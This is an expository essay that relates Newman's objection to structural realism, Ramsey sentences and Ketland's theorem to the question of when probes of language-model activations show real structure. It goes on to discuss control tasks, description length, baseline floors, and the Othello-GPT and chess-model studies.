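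Historians disagree about how much Russell gave up. Demopoulos and Friedman think that he dropped the purely structural view but never explained how we come to know anything beyond structure. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* defends him, arguing that his theory already allowed us to perceive some relations. Russell's book lists several, including before and after, positions within the visual field, and comparisons such as blue being more like green than like yellow. But these relations hold between perceptions, so Russell still needed a reason to think that they, or something like them, also hold between things nobody perceives. Landini, in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that Russell's letter was printed with a "not" missing. This would change our view of how Russell understood the challenge, but it would not affect Newman's proof.

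### Ramsey sentences

A defender of Russell could point out that scientific theories also make claims about things we observe, and that these claims might limit which relations will do. To test this idea, philosophers use a device that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1929. Take a small theory of fever with three laws:

(a) Every patient with a fever coughs.

(b) A patient has a fever exactly when she carries a germ.

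(c) No two patients carry the same germ.

Suppose that we can observe fevers and coughs, but not germs or who carries them. We get the theory's Ramsey sentence by replacing the theoretical terms "germ" and "carries" with variables:

Every patient with a fever coughs. There is also a class G of unobserved things and a relation K such that a patient has a fever exactly when she stands in relation K to a member of G, and no two patients stand in K to the same member.

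Now suppose three patients have a fever and all three cough. The Ramsey sentence is true as long as there are at least three unobserved things. These could be three grains of sand on Mars. We let G contain the grains and K link each feverish patient to a different grain. The original theory is about the cause of fever, but its Ramsey sentence requires only that feverish patients cough and that there are at least as many unobserved things as feverish patients.

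Demopoulos and Friedman argued that the same happens to any theory. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* (2004), gave the exact condition. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with relations on them, in which everything in the theory is true. Ketland proved that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that meets two conditions:

- The observable part of the model is isomorphic to the observable part of the world.
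- The unobservable part of the model has as many members as the unobservable part of the world.

The left-to-right direction is immediate, because if the Ramsey sentence is true, the world itself supplies such a model. For the other direction, Ketland uses Newman's method. He matches the model's observable things with the world's so that their relations agree, matches the unobservable things in any one-to-one way, and copies the model's theoretical relations onto the world.

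This corrects a small mistake by Demopoulos and Friedman, who required only that the theory be consistent and that its observational consequences be true. Ketland showed with an example from arithmetic that this isn't enough. The theory in the example is consistent and implies nothing false about the ordinary numbers. It implies that each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on lacks a certain property, but also that something has it. Every model of the theory must therefore contain something besides the ordinary numbers, so no model matches them.

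The result depends on several assumptions. Ketland divides objects and relations into observable and unobservable ones. He considers this division full of problems but adopts it because the philosophers he is discussing rely on it. He also replaces terms like "carries", which link observed things to unobserved ones. The most important assumption is that "some relation" covers every set of pairs. Demopoulos and Friedman add that we need set theory to guarantee that all these sets exist. Someone who, like Ludwig Wittgenstein in his *Tractatus*, did not count set theory as part of logic or mathematics could still regard the Ramsey sentence as an empirical claim.

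### Worrall's structural realism

The result matters most for John Worrall's structural realism. His main example was Augustin Fresnel's theory of light. In the 1820s Fresnel worked out how much light glass reflects, assuming that light is a vibration in an elastic ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept Fresnel's equations, which Worrall took to be the structure the theory had got right.

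This view is supposed to lie between scientific realism and constructive empiricism. Scientific realists believe that our best theories are approximately true. Constructive empiricists, following Bas van Fraassen, believe only that these theories fit everything observable. Worrall and Elie Zahar proposed in 2001 that the structural content of a theory is what its Ramsey sentence adds to the claim that the theory fits the observations. By Ketland's theorem, this addition is a claim about the number of unobservable things. In a later post, *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), Ketland concludes that this version of structural realism is more or less the same as constructive empiricism.

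Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, replies that a Ramsey sentence is far from an empty truth and has as much physical content as the original theory. He is right about the first point, since the Ramsey sentence of the fever theory is false if even one feverish patient doesn't cough. But it is hard to see how it could have as much physical content as the theory when grains of sand on Mars can make it true. Ketland also mentions a 1973 result by Jane English that Ramsey sentences which fit the observations cannot contradict one another. So even if two theories that fit the same observations disagreed completely about the cause of fever, their Ramsey sentences would be compatible.

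### Do only real or natural relations count?

Newman considered the objection that an arbitrary list of pairs isn't a real relation. He called a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it does hold between. His example was a relation that links one event with each of three others. Suppose we already know one structure of the four events and use a map of it to name them a, α, β and γ. Then the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links a with each of the other three. This relation is silly, but it is real by Newman's test, and a similar trick works for any structure and any number of events.

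A defender of Russell would therefore have to say that the relation is important, not merely real. Russell did distinguish important interpretations of a theory from unimportant ones. For example, we can interpret geometry as about sets of numbers, but the important interpretation is about physical space. Newman pointed out that this is a choice between two collections of objects, and we can make it because only one of them involves our perceptions. This distinction does not help us choose between relations on the same collection when we know only their shared pattern. Importance would then have to be a basic feature of the world that nobody can analyse, which Newman thought absurd.

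Carnap had found the same problem in his own system and described it in sections 153 to 155 of the *Aufbau*. To eliminate remembered similarity, he could not simply define it as the only relation with a certain structure, because rearranging the experiences always gives other relations with the same structure. For example, the pattern of resemblances among the five coloured experiences we used to illustrate quasi-analysis has two symmetries. This means 5!/2 = 60 relations among those experiences have the same structure, and only one of them is the actual resemblance. Carnap therefore defined remembered similarity as the only founded, or natural, relation with the right structure.

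To keep his definition purely structural, Carnap suggested that "founded" might be a basic concept of logic, because it applies to relations in every domain. Demopoulos and Friedman call this absurd, and say that Carnap did what Newman had refused to do. *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics* (MacBride 2021) argues that the concept has a legitimate claim to be both logical and metaphysical. But Carnap's reason is weak, because "known to somebody" also applies to relations in every domain, and nobody considers it a concept of logic. Requiring a founded relation removes the arbitrary lists, but we then need to know more about a relation than its structure.

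The American philosopher David Lewis later defended a similar idea without claiming that it belonged to logic. He held that some properties are natural, meaning that they make things objectively alike and give them causal powers. In his standard example, green is more natural than "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. A property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach it from perfectly natural ones. MacBride explains that Lewis also used the idea to limit what people can be thinking about. Someone who expects unexamined emeralds to be grue and wants grue things may behave just like someone who expects and wants green ones. Lewis held that we should attribute the more natural belief and desire unless we have a reason not to.

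Restricting the claim to natural relations blocks Newman's proof, because "Some natural relation has structure W" can be false. But we then have to accept an objective difference between natural and unnatural relations, and we need a way to find out which are natural. Dewar (2019), in *Ramsey Equivalence*, argues that even if we allowed the restriction, it would not save the Ramsey sentence as an account of structural content. On that account, two theories have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences are logically equivalent, and Dewar thinks this is the wrong test.

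### Links to observed things, causes and laws

Russell's letter suggests another solution: keeping the relations that link observed things with unobserved ones. In the fever theory, we could keep "carries" and let it mean that something is inside the patient's body. This rules out grains of sand on Mars. But the class G is still free, so we could pick any one cell from each feverish patient and call these cells G. The new Ramsey sentence would be true as long as each feverish patient had at least one unobserved thing inside her that was in nobody else. Keeping one relation makes the claim a little stronger, but it doesn't rule out much until the theory has more laws about where germs come from and how they spread.

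This solution also requires us to understand a relation that extends beyond what we perceive. Demopoulos and Friedman find Russell's use of it artificial because his theory had not allowed us direct knowledge of such relations, and he assumed this knowledge only when he needed it.

We could instead require that the theoretical relations be causal or follow from laws of nature. Melia and Saatsi (2006), in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, consider and reject several restrictions on which properties count, including naturalness and causal role. They prefer to add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the theory's language. Law (b) might then say that it is physically necessary that anyone who carries a germ has a fever. A bare list that pairs three patients with three grains of sand doesn't satisfy this law, because no law of nature requires the people on the list to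 have a fever.

In *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, Yudell (2010) objects that their solution works only if we also accept the restriction they reject. The fever theory shows why one might think so. Suppose we define K as the relation a patient has to a grain of sand when she has a fever and the grain is the one we have assigned to her. It is then physically necessary that anyone who has K to a grain has a fever, because we put the fever into the definition. To exclude K, we have to say that it isn't the right kind of relation, which brings us back to naturalness or something like it.

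### Putnam's "just more theory" reply

The philosopher Hilary Putnam developed a similar argument about language, apparently without knowing of Newman's. If a theory is consistent and fits all our observations, we can take a model of it with as many members as the world has things, match the two one to one, and let each theoretical word refer to the things matched with its referents in the model. Every sentence of the theory is then true. If nothing rules out this interpretation, a consistent theory that fits the observations can't be false.

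We might answer that "germ" refers to germs rather than grains of sand because germs caused people to introduce the word. Putnam replied that this is just more theory, so we can reinterpret "caused" along with all the other words. It would then stand for some relation between grains of sand and our use of the word "germ", and what we said about causes would still be true.

Lewis answered in 1984 that Putnam had mistaken the constraint on reference for a sentence describing it. If causes fix what our words refer to, an interpretation is wrong when it conflicts with the actual causes, whatever someone makes the word "cause" mean. I find Lewis's answer convincing.

 

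Putnam's argument, if it worked, would apply equally to every word, including "weight" and "tram", so it gives us no special reason to doubt claims about structure.

### Specifying the relation

Newman's own solution was to say which relation we mean. He suggested "causal proximity", which holds between events that overlap or happen near each other in space and time. We would then claim that physical events have structure W with respect to causal proximity, and that claim could be false.

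He illustrates the kind of inference involved with a large white screen. When we treat small patches of it, red marks appear that look like parts of concentric circles. We infer that the rest of the circles would appear if we treated the whole screen. This inference could be wrong, because the other spots that would turn red might lie elsewhere. By contrast, if there are enough untreated spots, some relation arranges them in circles whatever colour they would turn.

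Newman admitted that this solution has problems. We know about proximity from our perceptions, and we have to stretch the concept far to apply it to the insides of atoms. And if we can know one relation in the unperceived world directly, it is unclear why we can't know others. In *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, Smithson (2017) reports a common complaint that replies to Newman "give up the spirit" of structural realism. The complaint is fair when applied to Russell's original view, since each of these replies requires us to know something about a relation besides its pattern. It is weaker when we can examine both domains and choose a relation in each, as we can with a tram line and a map of it.

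The same distinction applies to language models. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, accept that it is trivial to say some relation has the same pattern as the distances between a model's words, but the claim is not trivial when it is about a relation we have named.

How much such a claim tells us depends on what else we specify. "Weight puts the key, the coin, the stamp and the pen in some linear order" is false only if two of them weigh the same. "The key is heaviest, then the pen, then the coin, then the stamp" picks out one of the 24 possible orders. We also have to choose the relation before we look at the results. Suppose we want the order key, pen, coin, stamp, and we try 20 unrelated properties, such as price and age, each equally likely to give any of the 24 orders. The chance that at least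 one gives that order is 1 − (23/24)²⁰, or about 57%. Newman's objection therefore defeats the claim that some relation has a given structure, but not the claim that a relation we specified in advance has it.

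## When is a successful probe trivial?

Newman's proof copies a structure onto any set with enough members, and a similar construction works for probes. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, describe a probe as a map from activations to independently chosen features, with limits on the form that the map can take. A successful probe therefore supports a claim of this kind:

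There is a map F of the permitted form such that, for every item, F(activation) ≈ label.

If F can be any function, this is almost always true. Suppose a language model produces a different activation for each city's name. A table that pairs each activation with the city's latitude is then a function. We could make an equally good table for the number of letters in each mayor's name, or for random numbers. The only requirement is that cities with different labels have different activations. As in Newman's case, we learn little more from the claim than that there are enough distinct things.

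### Fitting 4,000 cities exactly

Researchers usually permit only linear maps. A linear probe for latitude multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the formula is

latitude ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆.

This restriction isn't severe when there are enough dimensions. If you draw three dots on a sheet of paper, not all on one line, and choose any height above the paper for each, you can always tilt a flat board so that it passes through all three heights. If you add a fourth dot and choose its height too, the board usually can't pass through all four.

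The same thing happens with 4,096 dimensions and 4,000 cities. The probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers (the weights and the constant) and only 4,000 equations to satisfy, one for each city. Suppose the activations are in general position, meaning here that no city's activation is a weighted sum of the others. Then the equations have a solution whatever the latitudes are, and 97 of the probe's numbers remain free. A second probe fits the longitudes the same way, and both have an R² of exactly 1.

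Suppose we shuffle the coordinates, so that Paris gets Lima's and Lima gets Oslo's. The activations haven't changed, so the equations still have a solution and R² is again 1. The perfect fit follows from the number of dimensions and the number of cities, not from geography.

Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by testing the probe on cities it was not trained on. If the activations carry information about location, a probe trained on the true coordinates can place new cities roughly where they belong. A probe trained on shuffled coordinates will do no better than guessing the average, and often much worse. In practice, researchers also penalise large weights (ridge regression), because a probe that fits its training items exactly may predict new ones badly even when the activations carry the information.

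Real studies often have this many dimensions relative to their data. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could separate its training examples without error in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. *Before the Choice* (2026) used activations with 5,376 dimensions and only 2,625 training examples. It also shows that a probe's held-out score can be misleadingly low when the probe has too few training examples. The score on one of its control tests rose from 0.39 to 0.75 as the number of training examples grew from about 218 to 852.

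### Where the parallel with Newman stops

A probing study is more constrained than Newman's proof, which allows any matching. The activations and labels exist before anyone trains a probe, and the activation for "Paris" has to be matched with the coordinates of Paris. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, argues that structural knowledge is trivial if we know only that suitable relations exist, but far from trivial if we know how the relations between objects are structured, even without knowing which object is which. In a probing study, we also know which activation belongs to which city.

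The researchers can still choose the weights, but only using the training cities. The map could then be wrong about any of the held-out cities, so if a simple map predicts their labels, that is a nontrivial finding about the activations.

Researchers regain some of the freedom if they try many layers and kinds of probe and report the best held-out score. This is like trying 20 properties until one puts the key, the pen, the coin and the stamp in the desired order. The usual remedy is to choose the layer and the probe on a separate set of examples and use the test set only once. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) also shuffles the training labels, refits the probe and scores it on the true test labels, which shows how well the procedure scores by chance.

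Passing these tests doesn't show what the probe has found. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a linear probe distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out examples, and a shuffling test confirmed this was not luck. But the three kinds of problem came in different formats, which explained the whole result.

### Linear maps and random labels

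Restricting probes to linear maps makes it less likely that a probe computes the answer itself, a problem that held-out tests don't detect. A powerful probe could work out an Othello board from any activation that preserved the moves, and it would succeed on new games too. Ivanova and colleagues mention that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". We might be able to identify an object from the activity of someone's retina, but this wouldn't mean that the retina recognises objects.

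A linear probe can only take weighted sums, so the network has to do most of the computation. Linear maps are also a guide to what the next layer could easily use, but only a rough one because, as Ivanova and colleagues point out, most layers of a language model transform their input non-linearly. Alignment maps have a similar problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly weak assumptions that unrestricted maps can match any network with any algorithm.

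Even a linear probe can memorise labels, and a held-out test doesn't always reveal this. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. Their test sentences were new, but most of the words in them also occurred in the training sentences. A probe could therefore identify a word and output its usual part of speech, memorised during training, even if the activations didn't represent parts of speech.

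Hewitt and Liang created a control task that a probe can learn only by memorising each word's label. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

The linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real labels but also 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5, so we can learn much less about ELMo from its success. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy on the real labels hardly changed and selectivity rose to 16.6.

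*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are artificially easy memory tests that don't resemble language. They always give a word the same label, whereas a word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probes were applied to a network with random weights. This accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so it isn't a pure measure of the probe's capacity.

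I think the method works best when a particular shortcut would predict the random labels as well as it predicts the real ones. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether a model's activations partway through its written reasoning predict success. A probe could do well just by detecting how far the reasoning has got. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat the controls trained on the shuffled labels.

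### Untrained networks and description length

Untrained networks can set a high baseline. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's representations of individual words, less than one percentage point below its score on ELMo itself.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard methods of analysis found apparent responses. The test compares a probe's score on the trained network with its scores on B randomised networks. If k of them do at least as well, the p-value is

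p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised networks at any layer.

Another experiment probed the small language model Pythia-160m for the locations of places around the world. It kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer, and randomised the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45. The score fell to about 0.38 after the random layers, while the trained layers scored higher than the random ones, with a clear lead by the end. Much of the geographic information was therefore already in the embeddings. But the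 embeddings are trained too, so this baseline can show what the later layers add, but not whether the model has learned where places are.

Accuracy also hides how much effort a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send him a probe and then correct its mistakes, at a total cost of

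bits for the probe + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A label with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs three. In the example of the shuffled cities, Alice gains nothing by sending the probe, because it needs about as many freely chosen numbers as there are labels.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's word embeddings, their probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%), but sending the random labels took 267,000 bits, against 163,000 for the real ones. At the next layer, the random labels took 470,000 bits and the real ones 85,000. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs on the embeddings. Eight were more accurate on the random labels, but the random labels never had the shorter description length.

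A short description shows that the activations are regularly related to the labels, but that regularity might come directly from the text. For example, if every place name included its country, a probe could locate places quite well from a network that only preserved spelling.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, deals with this problem by placing each probe score between two reference points. The floor is how well some simple part or description of the input already predicts the label. The ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. Let T be the label, O the simple inputs and I the full input. Then

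floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

Here Var(T | O) is the variation that remains in the label once we know O, and E is the average over all cases. Each formula gives the best R² that anyone could achieve from those inputs. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalised score is the share of the headroom that a probe recovers:

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

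U is 0 for a probe that only matches the simple inputs, 1 for a probe that reaches the ceiling, and negative for a probe below the floor.

In Garg's analysis of scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, a probe had an R² of 0.81 in one dataset and 0.57 in another. The simple inputs alone gave 0.60 in the first and 0.13 in the second. With a ceiling of 0.97 in both datasets, the probes achieved 57% and 52% of the possible improvement over the simple inputs, so the two results are much closer than their R² values.

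The headroom can disappear because the label hardly depends on anything beyond the simple inputs, which raises the floor, or because the full input reveals little more than they do, which lowers the ceiling. Garg demonstrated a falling ceiling with small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. To weight the studies correctly, the transformers had to infer how much the true effects varied between them. When Garg switched to noisier studies, the R² for a quantity used in the weighting fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and U rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The data contained less information and the transformers extracted about the same share of it, so the lower R² is not evidence that their internal representation had deteriorated.

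### Four published probes and their floors

Garg then calculated floors for four well-known claims about language models and Othello-GPT. Each floor comes from predictors trained on the same examples as the probe, but given only a plain description of the input, such as short strings of letters. A city's name identifies the city, and so in principle its location, but the floor measures only what someone could learn from the training examples without knowing any geography.

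Garg could not estimate the ceilings for the language models and set them to 1, which can only lower a positive U. The reported values could still be too high, because a better text-based predictor could raise the floor and reduce U, so they are approximate.

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and headlines. Garg's baseline uses the two- to four-character strings in each name.

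| Dataset | Floor | Probe R² (7B / 70B model) | U (7B / 70B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

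Spelling explains a surprisingly large part of the score for world places, but the probes still recover most of what remains. In New York, however, many of the names contain a borough or a number, and the floor's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37. The larger model's score is within this interval and the smaller model's is below it, so these scores give no evidence of a map of the city. The low floor for entertainment may be partly due to how the data were split. Each creator's works were kept together in either the training set or the test set, so spelling clues from one creator's titles were of little use for another's.

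Garg used three increasingly informed predictors to set a baseline for probes of Othello-GPT. A predictor given only the square and the move number gets 62% of squares right, compared with 46% by chance. Adding information about the last few moves raises this to 66%. Also adding who placed a disc on each square and when, but ignoring all flips, raises it to 80%.

A linear probe that labels squares as black, white or empty scores only 74%, which gives a U of −0.30. When the labels are instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, the linear probe scores 99% against a floor of 81% and recovers 92% of the headroom. To check the comparison, Garg also gave linear probes both the placement information and the activations. Adding the activations improved accuracy by 18 percentage points for the relative labels and not at all for black and white.

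A non-linear probe for black and white scored 89%, which is 45% of the way from the 80% floor to a perfect score. This probably understates what the activations contain, because Garg trained on fewer positions than Li and colleagues, who originally reported a 1.7% error rate. If the 80% floor also applied to their games, their probe's score would be about 90% of the way from the floor to perfect.

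**Truth.** Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a single direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, predictors that use only the wording do little better than chance. But on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, these predictors are 97% to 99% accurate, probably because a statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is usually true whatever number comes next. The success of a probe trained and tested on these statements is therefore little evidence that the model represents truth.

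The better evidence comes from training on one subject and testing on another. When Garg trained the wording-based predictor on comparisons of numbers and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it was right 49% of the time, compared with 97% for the published probes. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the predictor scored 50% on negated translations, while the probes scored 96% and 99%.

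Probes trained only on "larger than" statements transferred badly to "smaller than" statements. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 got just 7% of them right, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter version got 55%. The wording-based predictor got none right, because wording that suggests a "larger than" statement is true suggests the opposite for a "smaller than" statement. The smaller model's probe had evidently learned something other than truth that also reverses between the two kinds of statement. A probe may therefore need varied training statements before it finds a direction that tracks truth across subjects.

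**User attributes.** Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Some probes take as input the activations after a prompt that asks the model about the user. Others, which the researchers used to steer the model, take the activations at the end of the user's message.

| Attribute | Floor from wording | Reading probe | Steering probe |
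|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A simple text classifier does about as well as the probes because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations while playing users with the given attributes, and the wording reveals those attributes. The classifier was just as accurate when Garg used only the user's side of the conversation. Its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, which suggests that some of the clues come from the writing style of the model playing the user.

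These results don't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a model of its users, because the floors are so high that even probes that detected such a model could barely score above them. A better test would use conversations in which the wording is uninformative or misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for a different question, which is what capabilities a model needs to answer a query. On 220 deceptively worded queries, the probes got 60% completely right, compared with 36% to 39% for three text-based predictors.

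### Information that a model does not use

Even a score well above the floor doesn't show that the model uses the information. Ivanova and colleagues describe an experiment by Ravichander and others, who inserted a property at random into half of a network's inputs. Probes could read the property from the activations, although it was irrelevant to the network's task.

Interventions can reveal the same gap in a language model. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* separated the three kinds of reasoning perfectly with probes, then tested whether the pattern the probes had found affected the model's reasoning. It found no functional link.

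## What do models trained on board games recover?

Board games come closest to giving a model structure without sensory content. Othello-GPT receives each move as an arbitrary number, which, unlike a photograph, shares no colours or shapes with the board. Li and colleagues could have assigned the numbers to squares differently and trained an equally good network. The network can learn about a square only from the moves that come before and after its number. The rules also determine the position after any sequence of moves, so researchers can check whether a probe reads every square correctly on every turn.

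### Reading the Othello board

This line of work began with chess. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed the game as a test of whether language models keep track of a changing situation, and used simple prompts to check how well its models tracked the board. Li and colleagues chose a simpler game and examined the network's internal activations.

"Emergent World Representations" trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether the network had memorised games, the paper trained a second one on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The second network's top prediction was still illegal in just 0.02% of test positions.

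The best non-linear probes misread 1.7% of squares, but the linear probes misread at least 20.4% at every layer, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained network. A powerful probe might compute the board itself instead of reading it from the network, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. But when Li and colleagues edited the activations, the network's predicted moves changed, which counts against this explanation. The edits even worked for 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach and that therefore could not have appeared in training. Predictions for these boards averaged 0.06 errors per position, against 2.59 without an edit.

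In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. When they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% with the original labels.

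The choice of labels can matter so much because a linear probe for black and white can fail even when a network holds everything needed to work out the colours. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe that reads m and t computes am + bt + k, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, which add up to 2k > 0. The two white cases require a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0, which add up to 2k < 0. Since k can't be both positive and negative, no choice of weights works.

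The new labels also made the edits simpler. Li and colleagues had adjusted activations step by step until the probe's output changed. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "theirs" to the activations at each layer, and the predictions then averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they added the direction for "empty" to erase a disc, the average was 0.02.

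Reading 64 squares correctly doesn't show that the network represents how they are arranged, since 64 separate probes would work just as well on a list of unrelated squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested for the arrangement with a single probe for the whole board. It learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each of the three states (mine, theirs and empty), and a linear map that turns an activation into a matrix B. The score for a square having a certain state is

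rᵀBf.

The probe was 99% accurate, although nothing in its design specifies which squares are adjacent. Lee and colleagues found that about 60% of the nearest vectors to each square's vector belonged to squares that touch it on the board. The distance between squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. That figure was 24% when they trained the same kind of probe on random codes for the same boards, and 3% when they coloured every square at random.

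The 24% shows that part of the layout can be recovered from the boards alone, without Othello-GPT. One likely reason is that adjacent squares often have related states, a kind of similarity that Carnap could have used. The rest must come from the network's activations. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT stores separate vectors for squares or uses them to choose moves.

### Chess from human games

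Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on a network that learned Othello from human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the network had too little training data. He trained two transformers on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times the number in the Othello set. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and by the tenth turn, none of 100 sampled games matched any game in the training data.

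A linear probe classified each square as empty or as holding one of twelve kinds of piece, with 99.6% accuracy on the larger model and 74.7% on the same network with random weights. Karvonen then found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. After this edit, 92% of the model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5% for the unedited model. The edit also made the probe's readings of some other pieces less distinct.

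The larger model also encoded information about the players' skill. A probe on its activations could distinguish games by weak players (rated below 1550) from games by strong ones (above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for the random network. Karvonen also had the model play from positions reached by 20 random moves. Adding a "skill" direction to its activations raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. The model had therefore learned about the process that produces game records, including both the players and the board.

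Chess records are less arbitrary than Othello-GPT's move numbers. Karvonen's models read one character at a time, so they read a move such as Nf3 as a piece, a letter and a digit. Squares in the same column share a letter, and squares in the same row share a digit. The models still have to learn how the letters are ordered and how the pieces move, but the notation already divides the board into rows and columns.

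### Four boards for the same games

We can work out Othello's starting position from its move sequences. In Li and colleagues' coordinates, the possible first moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4, which implies that the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4.

A square has eight symmetries: four rotations (counting the one that moves nothing) and four reflections. A quarter-turn in either direction puts white discs where the black ones should be, as do the left-right and top-bottom reflections. They would leave the game unchanged only if White moved first. The other four keep the opening position as it was:

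- leaving everything in place,
- turning the board by half a turn,
- reflecting it in the diagonal from A1 to H8,
- reflecting it in the diagonal from A8 to H1.

Flanking works the same way in every direction, so each of these transformations changes every legal game into another legal game. For example, a half-turn of the board changes a game that begins C5, C6 into one that begins F4, F3. The random games used for training are equally likely in every version, so frequencies don't distinguish the versions either.

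The half-turn moves every square, so no structural description fits only one square, and we can't identify any one square from legal play, however many games we see. The 60 playable squares fall into 18 groups of interchangeable squares: twelve groups of four, and six pairs on the long diagonals. The four opening moves form one group. The corners form two pairs, A1 with H8 and A8 with H1, because one long diagonal starts with two black discs and the other with two white discs.

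Accidents in the data can break the symmetry. Li and colleagues broke it when they removed every game beginning with C5, because each of the three non-identity symmetries sends C5 to a different opening. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) studies Othello-GPT using a file of games with a similar flaw. The games were in alphabetical order and somebody cut the file off at 45 megabytes, so one opening accounts for 10.78% of the games instead of 25%.

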